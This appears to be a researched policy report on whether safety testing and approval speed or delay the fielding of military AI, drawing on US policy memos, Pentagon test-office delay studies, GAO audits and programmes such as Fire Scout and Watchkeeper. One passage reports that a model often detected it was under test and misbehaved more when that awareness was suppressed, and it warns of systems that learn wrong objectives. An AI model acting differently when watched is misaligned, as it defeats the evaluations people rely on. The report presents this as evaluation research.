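# Does safety investment speed or slow the fielding of military AI?

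## What safety work and fielding mean, and the two opposing claims

Armed forces use military artificial intelligence (AI) software to search drone footage, pick out possible targets, steer uncrewed aircraft, plan supplies and, increasingly, draft paperwork. Much of this software now uses neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following an engineer's rules. Before troops rely on such a system, somebody usually tests it, limits what it can do, reviews it and teaches people to use it, which takes money and months of work.

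Officials and researchers disagree about whether those months of safety work speed or slow fielding overall. Some hold that safety work gets useful systems to troops sooner, because people adopt systems they trust and because faults cost more to repair once a system is in wide use. Others hold that it delays useful systems while rivals, above all China, move ahead. The dispute has been most open in the United States. President Joe Biden's administration put the first view at the centre of its policy on AI and national security in October 2024. In January 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the US government has called the Department of War since September 2025, adopted the second view.

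### Safety investment and its parts

Safety investment means the money, time and staff that go into making a system reliable and controllable and into showing that it is. US President Donald Trump's June 2026 order on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, defines a reliable system as one that performs as required under given conditions without failing. Under the order, a robust system keeps up its performance when circumstances change, even beyond the conditions its designers had in mind, and a controllable system is one that people can monitor and correct.

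Rules about which uses are acceptable fall outside this definition of safety work. A ban on letting software launch nuclear weapons and a company's refusal to sell its model for mass surveillance may both be wise, but neither makes a system work better. People often conflate such rules with safety work in political arguments.

The parts of safety investment affect the fielding schedule in different ways. Testing takes time before fielding, and it saves time only if it finds a fault that would have caused a longer delay later. Built-in safeguards require design effort at the start. One example is run-time assurance, in which a simple, trusted monitor takes over from a complex controller when the system is about to cross a safety limit. With such a monitor, engineers may be able to change the controller without retesting everything.

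Review and approval mostly involve waiting, since a file can sit in a queue for far longer than anyone spends reading it. An organisation can shorten that wait by deciding some questions early. The US Navy plans to do this through a new "AI War Council" that will approve in advance certain wartime changes to the rules for deploying AI, according to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026). Training takes hours from the people who will use the system, and it addresses the last stage of fielding, when they have the tool but do not yet trust it.

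An armed force can cut one of these parts and keep the others, so the effect of "less safety work" on speed depends on which part is cut. Delays caused by a shortage of testers can also be mistaken for delays caused by testing itself. In *AI Is Already at War* (2023), Michèle Flournoy, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, wrote that the Pentagon lacked the staff to test and evaluate AI products and had yet to build the processes and platforms for doing so. She wanted both faster adoption and stronger guardrails, and called the two aims only "seemingly in tension". When a test starts late because nobody is free to run it, the remedy is to hire more testers, which increases safety investment.

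### From prototype to routine use

In the United States, a large programme first goes through developmental testing, in which engineers check during design whether the system meets its specification. It then goes through operational testing, in which ordinary military users try it in realistic combat conditions. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (the Pentagon's test office) oversees this second stage independently of the people who run the programme. Software also needs an authority to operate, which is the security approval to run on a government network. Qualification is a broader term for any formal process in which a maker shows that a system meets a standard and an authority approves it for service. A system is fielded when units have it and have permission to use it in operations. In practice the steps overlap, and small or urgent purchases often skip some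 of them.

Accounts of how fast a military adopts AI tend to mix up four dates. The contract date is the day the buyer signs, and delivery is the day the product arrives. Authorised use starts when a unit may use the product in operations. Routine use starts when units rely on it, which can come long after fielding or never.

Project Maven shows how far apart these dates can be. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to have software search drone video for threats. Cameron Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House of Representatives subcommittee that the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project, had more than 50,000 users after a "seven-year journey". Despite this wide use, the system was only just becoming a programme of record, an established programme with its own place in the budget, when Stanley testified in May 2026.

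Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, also reported that the office had cut the time for awarding one flexible type of contract from years to as little as 45 days. That brings the first date forward, but it would have shortened Maven's seven years only slightly. According to Stanley, the early software could already sift video faster than an analyst, but it was of limited use to people who had to switch between eight disconnected screens. It caught on after engineers sat with analysts and built the tool around their work, and none of that delay came from testing or approval.

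GenAI.mil, the platform on which Pentagon staff use commercial AI models, spread much faster. It had 80,000 daily users at its launch in December 2025 and 1.5 million in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. Even this platform took half a year after launch to reach that scale, and training lagged behind access. Stanley put the platform's users at over 1.2 million in May and the number trained at more than 30,000, roughly one in forty.

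The answer can depend on whether fielding is dated from authorised use or from routine use. Skipping a test will usually bring authorised use forward, but its effect on routine use depends on what the test would have found and how users react to an untested system.

### The claim that safety speeds fielding

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave this claim its best-known form in an October 2024 speech at National Defense University. The speech marked the release of a new presidential memorandum on AI and a framework for managing the technology's risks. Sullivan admitted that the idea was "a little bit counterintuitive", but argued that making sure systems are secure and trustworthy "will actually enable us to move faster, not slow us down". He reasoned that "uncertainty breeds caution": people who doubt that a system is safe and reliable are slower to experiment with it and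 adopt it. The Pentagon's 2022 Responsible AI strategy had similarly made trust the goal of safety work, on the ground that commanders and troops will not make effective use of a system they distrust.

This claim involves two mechanisms. The first is that clear rules encourage adoption. In Breaking Defense's *Clear guardrails mean faster progress on AI*, officials who briefed reporters before the speech said that agencies experiment less and adopt less when law and policy leave them unsure of what they may do. A clear rule takes effort to write only once, however many systems it covers. The second mechanism is that operators use systems that testing has shown to work. The Pentagon has to pay for testing again with each new system, so this mechanism costs more, and it is the one in real dispute. Evidence that clear rules speed fielding doesn't show that long tests also speed it.

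Sullivan offered one historical example, the early railways, where safety standards allowed trains to run faster. But Sullivan credited the gain to "certainty, confidence, and compatibility", and compatible equipment would help a railway even if it made nobody safer. The example also concerns how fast trains ran once they were in service, and does not show that any railway opened sooner.

A newer version of the argument concerns more capable models. According to *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), armed forces have so far held back from giving AI important work mainly because it was not good enough. The paper predicts that as AI improves, a lack of trust will become the limit. An AI planner would be most useful with access to command systems, and a cyber tool with access to the open internet, but the paper expects commanders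 to grant such access only to systems they can count on. This forecast is plausible, though it depends on commanders withholding access from systems they have reason to doubt, which they may not do under the pressure of a war.

### The claim that slowness is the greater risk

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the opposing view on 9 January 2026 in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026). Under the heading "Speed Wins", he described military AI as a race for the foreseeable future and asked the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". He also named testing, certification and authorisations to operate among the "blockers" to eliminate.

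Hegseth did not define "alignment." AI researchers commonly use the word for whether a system pursues the objectives people intended, and CNAS reads the memo in that sense. CNAS also points to the glossary of the Pentagon's AI office, where alignment measures how well models represent human preferences or values. Both meanings are narrower than safety, since a system can pursue the right goal and still fail because of a timing error in its software. But the memo lists testing and certification as obstacles a few paragraphs later, so it is fair to read the ranking as a view of safety work in general.

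The second claim accepts a trade-off between safety and speed. Hegseth acknowledges that haste carries a risk but judges that risk the smaller one. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal comment on the memo, objects to the premise. It argues that by treating oversight and speed as a zero-sum choice, the Pentagon turns what used to be a baseline into an exception open to negotiation.

The two claims are therefore not quite opposites. Sullivan made a factual claim about whether safety work speeds or slows fielding, which evidence can support or contradict, while Hegseth judged which of two harms is worse. If checking saves time, the Pentagon is accepting a danger and getting nothing in return. If checking adds time, somebody still has to weigh months of delay against the risk of accidents, and data on schedules can't settle that.

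The memo contains a better argument for haste than its most quoted sentence. Hegseth wanted AI tools in operators' hands early, with feedback "within days not years" and constant updates, in projects where failure "accelerates learning and improvement". On this view, early use is a form of testing, and a more realistic one than laboratory testing. The argument is strong for tools whose failures do little harm and are easy to notice.

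Both men wanted to field AI quickly. Sullivan told the same audience that the United States had to deploy AI in national security faster than its rivals. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reports that the January strategy shares much with its Biden-era predecessor from 2023, including the push to adopt commercial models quickly, but drops any mention of ethical use.

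The argument inside the government continued after January 2026. In his June order, Trump revoked the memorandum that Sullivan had announced and blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption. He also promised "rigorous oversight" and gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of the order by two former officials. Vinh Nguyen, once the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, reads the order as requiring speed and safeguards together. Michael Horowitz, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, finds more continuity with Biden's policy than change, but doubts that the administration will carry out what it has written.

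The armed services also differ. In its April strategy, the Department of the Air Force (2026) promises validation "built for the speed of AI" and shared, accredited pipelines in which its staff can develop, test and deploy models. This is close to Sullivan's position. The Decoder reported that the Navy's July 2026 strategy repeats Hegseth's ranking almost word for word.

### A simple account of time

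A short sum makes it easier to see where the two sides part:

*expected time to routine use = building + checking + (chance that a fault reaches users × time lost to it) + time until users rely on the system*

"Expected" means the average over many programmes of the same kind, so the third term averages the time lost to serious faults over all of them. If half of such programmes suffer a fault that leads to ten months of withdrawal and repair, the average loss is five months. Extra checking makes the second term larger, but its defenders hope it makes the third and fourth terms smaller.

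The figures below are invented and serve only to show how the sum behaves. All times are in months.

| Case | Building | Checking | Chance of fault | Time lost to a fault | Until users rely on it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light checking, costly fault | 12 | 2 | 0.5 | 10 | 6 | 25 |
| Heavy checking, costly fault | 12 | 6 | 0.1 | 10 | 4 | 23 |
| Light checking, cheap fault | 12 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 20.5 |
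| Heavy checking, cheap fault | 12 | 6 | 0.1 | 1 | 4 | 22.1 |

If a fault takes ten months to repair, heavy checking is two months faster overall than light checking. It adds four months of checking but saves an expected four months of repairs and two months of hesitation among users. If a fault takes only one month to repair, the same checking saves a total of 2.4 months, so light checking is 1.6 months faster. With the other numbers fixed, the two approaches take equally long when a fault takes five months to repair.

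So heavier checking pays, in time alone, whenever

*extra checking < (fall in the chance of a fault × time lost to a fault) + time saved in winning users over*

Small changes to the inputs can reverse the result. If users take six months to rely on the system regardless of testing, both approaches need 25 months when faults are costly, so the whole advantage of heavy checking in the first pair came from trust. The result also depends on how well testing finds faults, because heavy checking comes out ahead only if it brings the chance of a fault below 0.3.

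That last condition is a serious one for AI, because engineers can't predict a large neural network's behaviour from its code the way they can trace the logic of conventional software. Some models also behave better when they detect a test. CNAS cites evaluations in which Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated over 80 percent of the time that it might be under test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with that awareness, it misbehaved more. Six months of testing might therefore lower the chance of a fault much less for an AI model than for a conventional program.

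This only partly favours Hegseth's side. Faults that testers miss can be serious. CNAS warns that a system that has learned the wrong objective may work well until it meets a situation where the right and wrong objectives call for different actions, and that may first happen in combat. Learning from failure in the field works less well if the failure stays hidden for a year.

The time lost to a fault also varies widely within what the Pentagon calls AI. The January strategy covers both GenAI.mil, where a typical failure might be a bad draft that a clerk throws away, and Swarm Forge, a project for finding new ways to fight with AI. The most serious faults can lead to accidents like the one in 1991, when a timing error kept a Patriot missile battery from intercepting an Iraqi Scud and 28 American soldiers died. A single rule on how much to check would be too strict for some systems or too lax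 for others.

The sum leaves out any harm from a fault other than delay, so the 28 deaths would count only as a number of months. It also treats building and checking as separate stages, although good developmental testing runs alongside design. Finally, it covers only one release of one system. Hegseth wants the newest models from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI, to reach troops within 30 days of public release. A six-month check on every version would miss that target. To meet it, the military would have to shorten the checks or reuse much of the work from one version to the next, which the Air Force hopes its shared pipelines will allow.

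Each unit of safety work delays a developer by some amount, which is negative where the work saves time. In the first pair of rows, four more months of checking shorten the total by two months, so the delay is minus half a month per month of checking. In the second pair, it is plus 0.4 months. The advice drawn from formal models of races between AI developers differs greatly depending on that number.

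### Why the evidence is hard to read

Nobody runs the same programme twice, once with heavy testing and once with light, so researchers have to compare different programmes, or one programme before and after a rule change. Other things differ in both cases. A new radar may be late because of its tests, its supplier or its budget. Flournoy gives an example of a delay unrelated to safety. Congress fixes most Pentagon spending in advance, so a useful AI tool that appears in 2023 may have to wait for the 2025 budget.

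Riskier systems also get more testing. A nuclear-capable bomber is tested more than a scheduling app and takes far longer to enter service, but it would take far longer even if the tests took no time. A simple comparison of heavily and lightly tested systems therefore overstates how much testing slows fielding. There is also a bias in what people can observe, because schedules show the months a test takes but not the accident it prevented.

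Reforms are often introduced together. The Department of War, for example, listed testing, security approvals, data sharing, contracting and hiring among the blockers to remove. If AI reaches units sooner after 2026, the reason could be faster contracts or lighter tests.

The people who publish the figures have an interest in them. Stanley, who heads the office that runs Maven and GenAI.mil, was testifying to legislators who help decide its funding. Stanley reported that AI tools helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the 2026 war with Iran, but gave no figure for how often those tools were wrong. Under the January strategy, the same office sets the measures of speed and use by which the Pentagon will judge its AI projects, and future funding decisions will rest mainly on some of those measures. On the other side, testing offices gain when tests look valuable, and outside experts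 may have ties to companies. Flournoy, for example, disclosed past or current advisory roles at two AI firms.

Even a simple count of users can mislead. Stanley reported just over 1.2 million users of GenAI.mil in mid-May 2026, and The Decoder reported 1.5 million daily users for June. Both can be true only if the platform grew by about a quarter within weeks and nearly everyone with an account opened it every day. The two figures probably measure different things, and neither measures how many of those users had come to depend on the platform.

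## Does testing delay weapons programmes, or do the faults it finds?

In 2011, 2014 and 2017, the Pentagon's test office examined why American weapons programmes run late. It concluded that the delays came mostly from faults that testing exposed, and seldom from the tests themselves. If so, cutting tests would save less time than Hegseth's memo implies, because the faults would remain. The programmes it studied were for aircraft, missiles, ships, radios and conventional software, so the findings apply to AI only by analogy.

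### What the test office counted

The test office, usually called DOT&E, gave its fullest account in *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014). Its analysts started with the 320 programmes the office oversaw in April 2014. They kept those that had slipped by six months or more and had a full-rate production decision dated after 2000, except for a few classified cases. A full-rate production decision is the approval to build a system in its full planned numbers, and it normally follows operational testing. The remaining 115 programmes had delays of up to 15 years.

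The analysts marked which of five kinds of problem had contributed to each programme's delay. Two of the five were faults found in developmental testing and faults found in operational testing. Most programmes had several kinds of problem, so the counts add up to more than 115.

| Problem that contributed to the delay | Programmes (of 115) |
|---|---|
| Faults found in testing | 87 |
| – in developmental testing only | 38 |
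| – in operational testing only | 17 |
| – in both | 32 |
| Programmatic problems (funding, scheduling, management) | 72 |
| Manufacturing, software development, integration or quality control | 61 |
| Problems in conducting the test (ranges, targets, instruments, procedures) | 26 |

All 26 programmes with problems in conducting tests also had at least one other cause of delay. The office called the idea that testing delays programmes "a common misperception". Management problems were more common in programmes with the worst cost growth, affecting 28 of the 34 whose cost growth had triggered the most serious kind of report to Congress and 44 of the other 81.

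The Navy accounted for 16 of the 26 cases of trouble in conducting tests, because a realistic test at sea needs ships, crews and practice targets that are often in use elsewhere. In one test of a system for sharing radar data between aircraft and ships, the Navy missed planned events because it did not have permission from the civil aviation authority to switch on the aircraft's sensors. Spare parts also arrived late, data recording failed, and too few aircraft were available. More resources for testing would have prevented much of this, which supports Flournoy's complaint about the shortage of testers.

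The smaller 2011 study, which Gilmore described in *Key Issues Causing Program Delays in Defense Acquisition* while head of the test office, covered 67 programmes with long delays or severe cost growth. Testing had exposed faults in 56 of them, and eight had trouble conducting tests. Only one, an Army battlefield computer network, was delayed by a test problem alone. It lost a year because the unit that was supposed to try it out had deployed. By 2014 the office listed the network's delay as two years and gave a second cause. The finding that test problems never acted alone therefore depends on the reclassification of one case.

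The 2017 update, in DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2018), shows much the same pattern for the Army. Of 39 delayed Army programmes, 31 had faults found in testing. Four had trouble conducting tests, and all four also had some other problem.

### What the counts leave out

Programme managers had complained that testers drove up costs and stretched schedules. The test office was judging its own work when it answered them, since it chose the categories and filled them in itself. The one check at the time came from the Pentagon's acquisition chief, who commissioned a separate team to interview senior officials on both sides. According to Gilmore, the team found no significant evidence that testers typically added unplanned requirements, cost or time. That finding deserves some weight because the acquisition chief's own managers were among those complaining, but it rests on interviews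 and covers only unplanned additions.

Schedules normally include time for testing. If a programme plans 18 months of tests and finishes them on time, the test office records no delay, even if six months would have been enough. The studies therefore cannot show whether planned testing is too long, which is a large part of the critics' objection to testing.

They also count causes without measuring how much delay each one caused. A programme that lost three weeks to a missing target and four years to a faulty engine would count once under each heading. The 2014 study covers only late programmes, so it can't compare them with programmes that arrived on time. Testers probably find faults in nearly every complex weapon, including those that arrive on time. If so, the count of 87 out of 115 is weaker evidence that faults cause delays than it seems.

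It can also be hard to separate delay caused by faults from delay caused by testing. One of the 115 programmes, a missile-warning and jamming system for Marine Corps helicopters, had its fielding decision delayed by six months. DOT&E attributed the delay to faults found in testing and recorded no problem with the tests, but its account is largely about checking. Each hour of flight produced ten terabytes of data to analyse, and engineers had to retest the system after every software update. Coding each update and getting clearance to fly with it took six to eight weeks on average. The faults made this work necessary, but the length of the delay depended on how quickly the Navy could analyse the data, retest the system and approve the updates. A military that took six to eight weeks to update an AI model would miss Hegseth's 30-day target for new models, even if each update needed only one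 round of clearance.

A fault can also delay a programme by years if testers look for it too late. Spider, a networked landmine system, reached full-rate production seven years behind schedule. Developmental testers had concentrated on technical requirements and paid little attention to whether soldiers could operate the system. When soldiers tried it in operational testing, they could not operate it. The Army needed further rounds of trials, better software and more training before Spider passed in November 2012. An early trial with ordinary soldiers would have added a few weeks of testing and might have prevented years of delay.

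But earlier testing helps only if managers act on the results. An Army vehicle for detecting nuclear, biological and chemical hazards broke down too often in developmental testing, but the programme went ahead to operational testing anyway. The vehicle broke down there too, and the production decision came more than four years late.

The studies record how much time programmes lost after a fault was found, but they don't estimate how much time they would have lost if the fault had reached users. The studies therefore can't show whether testing saved time overall. Some of the faults may never have mattered in use, and the months spent repairing those were a delay caused by testing, even though the office attributes them to the faults.

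### Checks from outside the test office

In *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined disputes between the test office and the programmes it oversees. GAO asked the armed services which programmes had had a serious dispute over operational testing since 2010, and they named 42 out of 454. The services had good reason to name every case they could, so the low number is evidence in the test office's favour.

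GAO's auditors then examined ten of the worst disputes. They judged that the test office had raised valid concerns in all ten, and that three of the disputes had considerable effects on cost or schedule. Two mainly affected cost. In one, testers wanted an uncrewed ship for firing missiles at a new destroyer's defences, and Navy officials objected to the ship, which would cost an estimated $320 million to $470 million. In the other, the F-35 fighter needed better equipment for simulating enemy radars, and the Pentagon set aside about $491 million for it. In the third dispute, testers wanted to set off an explosive charge in the water near a new aircraft carrier before its first deployment, to see what would break. This could have caused a delay, estimated at one to six months.

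A Marine Corps combat helmet is a smaller case but bears more directly on speed, because the Marines had asked for it urgently. Shortly before the helmet's first formal test, the test office issued a common standard for testing helmets, which forced the Marines to change their procedures. The helmet failed, partly because of the test methods, then passed a second test in late 2011. A manufacturing change later weakened it, and it failed against small-arms fire in June 2012 before passing again in April 2013. Programme officials counted about 12 months of delay and blamed the new standard for some of it. The test office mainly blamed the manufacturer's problems and additional tests that the programme had chosen to run. Both contributed, but GAO did not determine how many months of delay each caused.

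Another of the ten disputes shows how a delay caused by a test requirement can be classified under other causes. The Marine Corps was changing the semiconductor in a new radar during early production, and planned to complete operational testing on the old version. The test office insisted on testing the new version, which would make up 80 percent of the radars built. This was sensible, but it meant operational testing had to wait for the new radars. In its own study, the test office listed the radar's delay under programmatic problems and faults found in developmental testing.

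Disputes are also an incomplete measure of delay. A manager who expects to lose an argument may accept six more months of tests without complaint, and the programme would not be among the 42. Between 2010 and 2014 the test office approved 620 test plans and rejected 14 documents, but those counts do not measure how long approvals took. Officials told GAO that approvals sometimes took too long, and that senior testers occasionally refused plans their own staff had accepted.

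In *Understanding Acquisition Speed for the Defense Department's Costliest and Most Complex Programs* (2020), Morgan Dwyer, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, measured how long more than 200 programmes going back to the 1960s took. The average time from formal start to first operational capability was 6.9 years. Dwyer then compared programmes begun when the Secretary of Defense's office was supervising closely with those begun when it had handed much of that authority to the armed services. Programmes begun under looser supervision took 15.6 months longer on average, which does not fit the view that central oversight slows programmes down.

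Dwyer acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Oversight covers budgets, designs and contracts as well as testing, and the periods differ in other ways, including which weapons the Pentagon was building. To explain the result, Dwyer suggests that strong supervisors stop the services from promising unrealistic dates. Programmes that promised to be faster than similar earlier ones did tend to slip further, but this optimism accounted for only a small part of the variation. Optimism also affects how to read the test office's studies, since a delay can be long because the original date was never achievable.

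Testing's share of cost depends on whether it is measured against development cost or total acquisition cost. Gilmore put the added cost of operational testing at 0.65 percent of total acquisition cost, averaged over 78 programmes. RAND, a research organisation, has put testing at 21 percent of development cost for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons. The figures are compatible, because they use different denominators and Gilmore's leaves out developmental testing. If an aircraft cost $2 billion to develop and $18 billion to build, testing at RAND's rate would cost $420 million, or 2.1 percent of the whole programme. Neither figure measures time, but RAND's is the better guide to how much of a development team's effort goes into testing.

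### Late decisions and late weapons

Faults caused most of the delay to THAAD, a ground-based system for shooting down ballistic missiles. Its interceptor failed six times in a row in flight tests that began in the mid-1990s, each time in a different way. In one test a connector failed to separate from the booster, and in another a software error caused the failure. DOT&E blamed most of the failures on poor quality control and manufacturing. Two successful flights followed, but the Pentagon cancelled the rest of the series, and flight testing stopped for five years while engineers redesigned the missile.

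Flight tests of the new missile started in the 2006 fiscal year and went well, but testing itself now caused problems. The agency in charge could not build targets fast enough, and two targets failed in 2008 and 2009, which prevented planned flights. The Army conditionally accepted its first two batteries in the 2012 fiscal year, with some tests and repairs still to finish. This was ten years later than first planned and two years later than the schedule set in 2006.

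The test office counted THAAD once under each of its five causes of delay, but those causes accounted for very different amounts of time. The shortage of targets arose after 2006, so it can explain at most about two of the ten years, while the redesign took five. Skipping the early flights would not have given the Army a working defence any sooner, because a missile with those defects would also have failed against a real attack. The faults were also easy to recognise because the interceptor missed. A fault that makes an AI system pick the wrong target one time in 50 would be harder to detect in a handful of trials.

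The MQ-9 Reaper, an armed uncrewed aircraft, is on the same list with a delay of more than seven years. The delay was to the full-rate production decision, and the Air Force went on receiving aircraft throughout. Operational testing had found that the Reaper did not meet all its main requirements, and the Air Force began redesigning it. Commanders also kept asking for urgent new features, each of which required more changes to hardware and software. Meanwhile, the Air Force bought a new batch nearly every year from 2004. It eventually dropped the production decision because it would already have bought nearly all the Reapers by the time the redesigned aircraft finished testing.

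The Reaper's seven-year formal delay therefore caused little or no delay for units in the field. The longest delay in the 2014 study, for the PAC-3 version of the Patriot missile system, is similar. The system had failed to meet all its requirements in 2002 and shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The Army went without a full-rate production decision but kept buying missiles every two years. In about half of the 115 cases, the date that slipped was a full-rate production decision, so the study can overstate how long troops waited. Fielding systems before that decision also weakens testing as a safeguard, because troops receive them before engineers have corrected the faults that testers found.

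Users benefit more from some such early deliveries than from others. The Army rushed 66 Spider systems to units in 2009, three years before Spider passed its tests, and units reported only limited use. This is consistent with soldiers being unable to work the system, and is a small example of a weapon being authorised long before it is routinely used. Early fielding went better for Gray Eagle, another armed uncrewed aircraft. In 2008 the Defense Secretary ordered the Army to field it quickly, and testers ran their trials during units' regular pre-deployment training. According to DOT&E, this added no time to the rapid fielding schedule. The trials also gave the programme early evidence about reliability, and the aircraft later performed in the field much as they had in testing.

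Of the 115 programmes, the one most similar to military AI is a database that matches fingerprints and other biometric data to identify possible enemies. From 2010 the Army tried four times to install an upgrade, and each time had to go back to the old version. DOT&E blamed poor control of software changes and developmental testing that was too lax and unrealistic. Nobody had run an independent operational test in the system's ten-year history. Two military commands eventually asked the test office to step in. The upgrade passed its test in 2014 and went into service, after too little testing had delayed it by about four years. Programme officials told GAO that the testers had been "a positive forcing factor" in meeting their schedule.

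### Replicator and the newest programmes

Weapons programmes also run late for reasons that have little to do with tests or faults. In 2023 the Biden administration launched Replicator to deliver several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026). Most were Switchblades, flying munitions that cost about $100,000 each and had already struggled in Ukraine.

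Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed two officials who had worked on Replicator, and both blamed bureaucracy. The initiative had no budget line and drew on the armed services' money, so the services required it to use their existing contracts. A committee from the services chose the aircraft, and some members may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. Two offices then managed the Switchblade, one for the aircraft and the other for its explosive charge. Steckler adds that American industry was too weak to build drones in large numbers.

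The officials did not mention testing in their explanation, but two interviews are thin evidence, and the Switchblade was an existing product. A programme that had to prove that a new autonomous drone worked could well have spent longer on tests. Steckler lists testing among eight barriers to military AI in general, and wants the Pentagon to modernise it without severely weakening it.

The most recent audits point to a problem that arises before formal testing starts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reviewed 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes and found that the major ones now take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. This is the total time from start to delivery, although the headline of Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) presents it as a delay. The average is much longer than Dwyer's 6.9 years, but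 Dwyer's sample goes back six decades and includes many upgrades to existing weapons, which tend to be quicker.

GAO blames delays on over-optimistic schedules and technology that is not ready. Since 2018 the Pentagon has run a fast track for programmes that should finish within five years. Of the 40 programmes that entered it by 2025, 18 began with immature technology, and some of these have since ended without producing anything that units could use. A demanding trial before entry might have saved these programmes time by returning the technology for further development. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that the Pentagon cut the test office's workforce in 2025, so new programmes are less likely to face such scrutiny later.

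The average was still 12 years when GAO published *Weapon Systems Acquisition* on 3 December 2026. In it, GAO attributed late and unsuitable weapons to how the services decide what they need and manage related programmes, including their difficulty in using feedback from troops. But GAO also thinks current testing can slow fielding. It has repeatedly urged the Pentagon to rewrite its testing policies around short cycles of design and trial, so that faults are found while they are still cheap to fix. The Pentagon has agreed to many of these recommendations but has not yet fully carried them out.

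## Cases where approval itself cost time

An approval process can itself cause delay, through queues, repeated reviews or standards written for other equipment, and the test office's studies would have missed much of it. This delay is the best evidence that critics of safety work have. In November 2026 Hegseth issued guidance on counter-drone weapons to reform what *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) calls "historically lengthy approval processes". In each of the cases below, some of the lost time went into finding and repairing real faults and some into waiting, and a lighter process would have saved only the time spent waiting.

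### Fire Scout

The MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed surveillance helicopter, appears to be a clear case of slow approval, and Steckler uses it to illustrate the burden of testing. After an urgent request in 2011, the US Navy gave Northrop Grumman a $262 million contract in 2012, and the helicopter flew a year later. The Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019, after six years of development, operational assessments and safety assessments.

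Official records allow a finer division of the 86 months between contract and clearance.

| Period | Months | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2012 to October 2013 | 18 | From contract to first flight |
| October 2013 to April 2018 | 54 | Developmental testing, and waiting for ships |
| April 2018 to March 2019 | 11 | Operational testing |
| March to June 2019 | 3 | From the end of testing to clearance |

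Operational testing took 11 of the 86 months. The Navy declared the helicopter ready for use on 28 June 2019 (Department of Defense, 2019), before DOT&E reported to Congress that September. DOT&E found that the helicopter was neither effective nor suitable in operations and was not secure against cyberattack, and the Navy agreed. The helicopter's video and control link was unreliable, its camera performed poorly, and its operators had too much to do.

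Most of the time passed between the first flight and the start of operational testing. In GAO's *Assessments of Selected Weapon Programs* (2017), the programme office said it was waiting for a Littoral Combat Ship, a type of small warship, to become available so that it could finish testing. In Defense Daily's *Navy’s MQ-8C Fire Scout IOC Delayed a Year*, the programme manager reported "very few problems in test" and blamed the delay on the ships, which were in "very high demand". The helicopters logged only about 1,350 hours of developmental testing, roughly 25 a month. Engineers need time between flights to study the results, but the delay looks more like the result of a shortage of ships than of too much testing.

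Testers had to wait for ships partly because the helicopter's purpose had changed. It was originally due to serve US Africa Command, mainly with special operations forces, from the 2014 fiscal year, according to Defense Industry Daily's *MQ-8 Fire Scout VTUAV Program*. The Navy then moved it into a regular programme built around the Littoral Combat Ship, so testers needed one of those ships. This part of the delay best fits the critics' complaint, because an urgent request had to wait for the test conditions of a different programme.

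The programme's cost problems had other causes. In 2014 the Navy dropped its planned purchases after the Defense Secretary capped Littoral Combat Ships at 32 instead of 52 (USNI News, 2014). The same year the programme exceeded a legal limit on growth in cost per aircraft. GAO describes a restructuring with smaller orders and attributes none of the extra cost to testing or certification.

GAO also found that the Navy had bought the helicopter through a rapid process that let it skip many standard steps for reducing risk. Later problems suggest that some of that risk was real. According to Steckler, a series of accidents in 2020 grounded the fleet for months. DOT&E's *MQ-8 Fire Scout Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS)* reports that a fleet-wide pause in flights from ships interrupted a test begun in April 2021. According to DOT&E's *MQ-8 Fire Scout* (2022), the Navy deployed an upgraded version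 aboard USS Milwaukee in December 2021, but cut short a test at sea after seven days in May 2022 because of high seas and the system's limited availability.

The Navy stopped testing the MQ-8C in March 2024 and began to retire the fleet. DOT&E's *MQ-8C Fire Scout* (2024) rated the upgraded version neither effective nor suitable, and the helicopter still had the weakness to cyberattack that testers had reported in 2019. Better access to ships might have saved a year or more, but faster clearance beyond that would mostly have fielded an unreliable helicopter sooner.

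### Watchkeeper and Euro Hawk

Two European programmes are stronger evidence that approval can cause delays. Both involved airworthiness certification, in which an authority confirms that an aircraft is safe to fly. The rules developed around crewed aircraft and fit uncrewed ones awkwardly, because the people at risk are on the ground or in other aircraft.

The British Army ordered Watchkeeper, a surveillance drone based on the Israeli Hermes 450, in 2005. It expected to have the drone in service around 2010 but received clearance only in 2014. Britain had tightened its rules in the meantime. A Nimrod patrol aircraft had caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, and Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry found that the work meant to prove the aircraft safe had become a paperwork exercise. The Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010, so the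 Watchkeeper team had to produce evidence for a regulator created after the contract was signed.

Some of the four-year delay thus came from having to meet a new standard partway through the project. It is hard to say how much, because the programme had technical problems over the same period. Certification also did not catch every problem. Five Watchkeepers crashed between October 2014 and June 2018, and military inquiries traced the early crashes partly to how the automatic landing software behaved. The government announced in November 2024 that it would retire the fleet.

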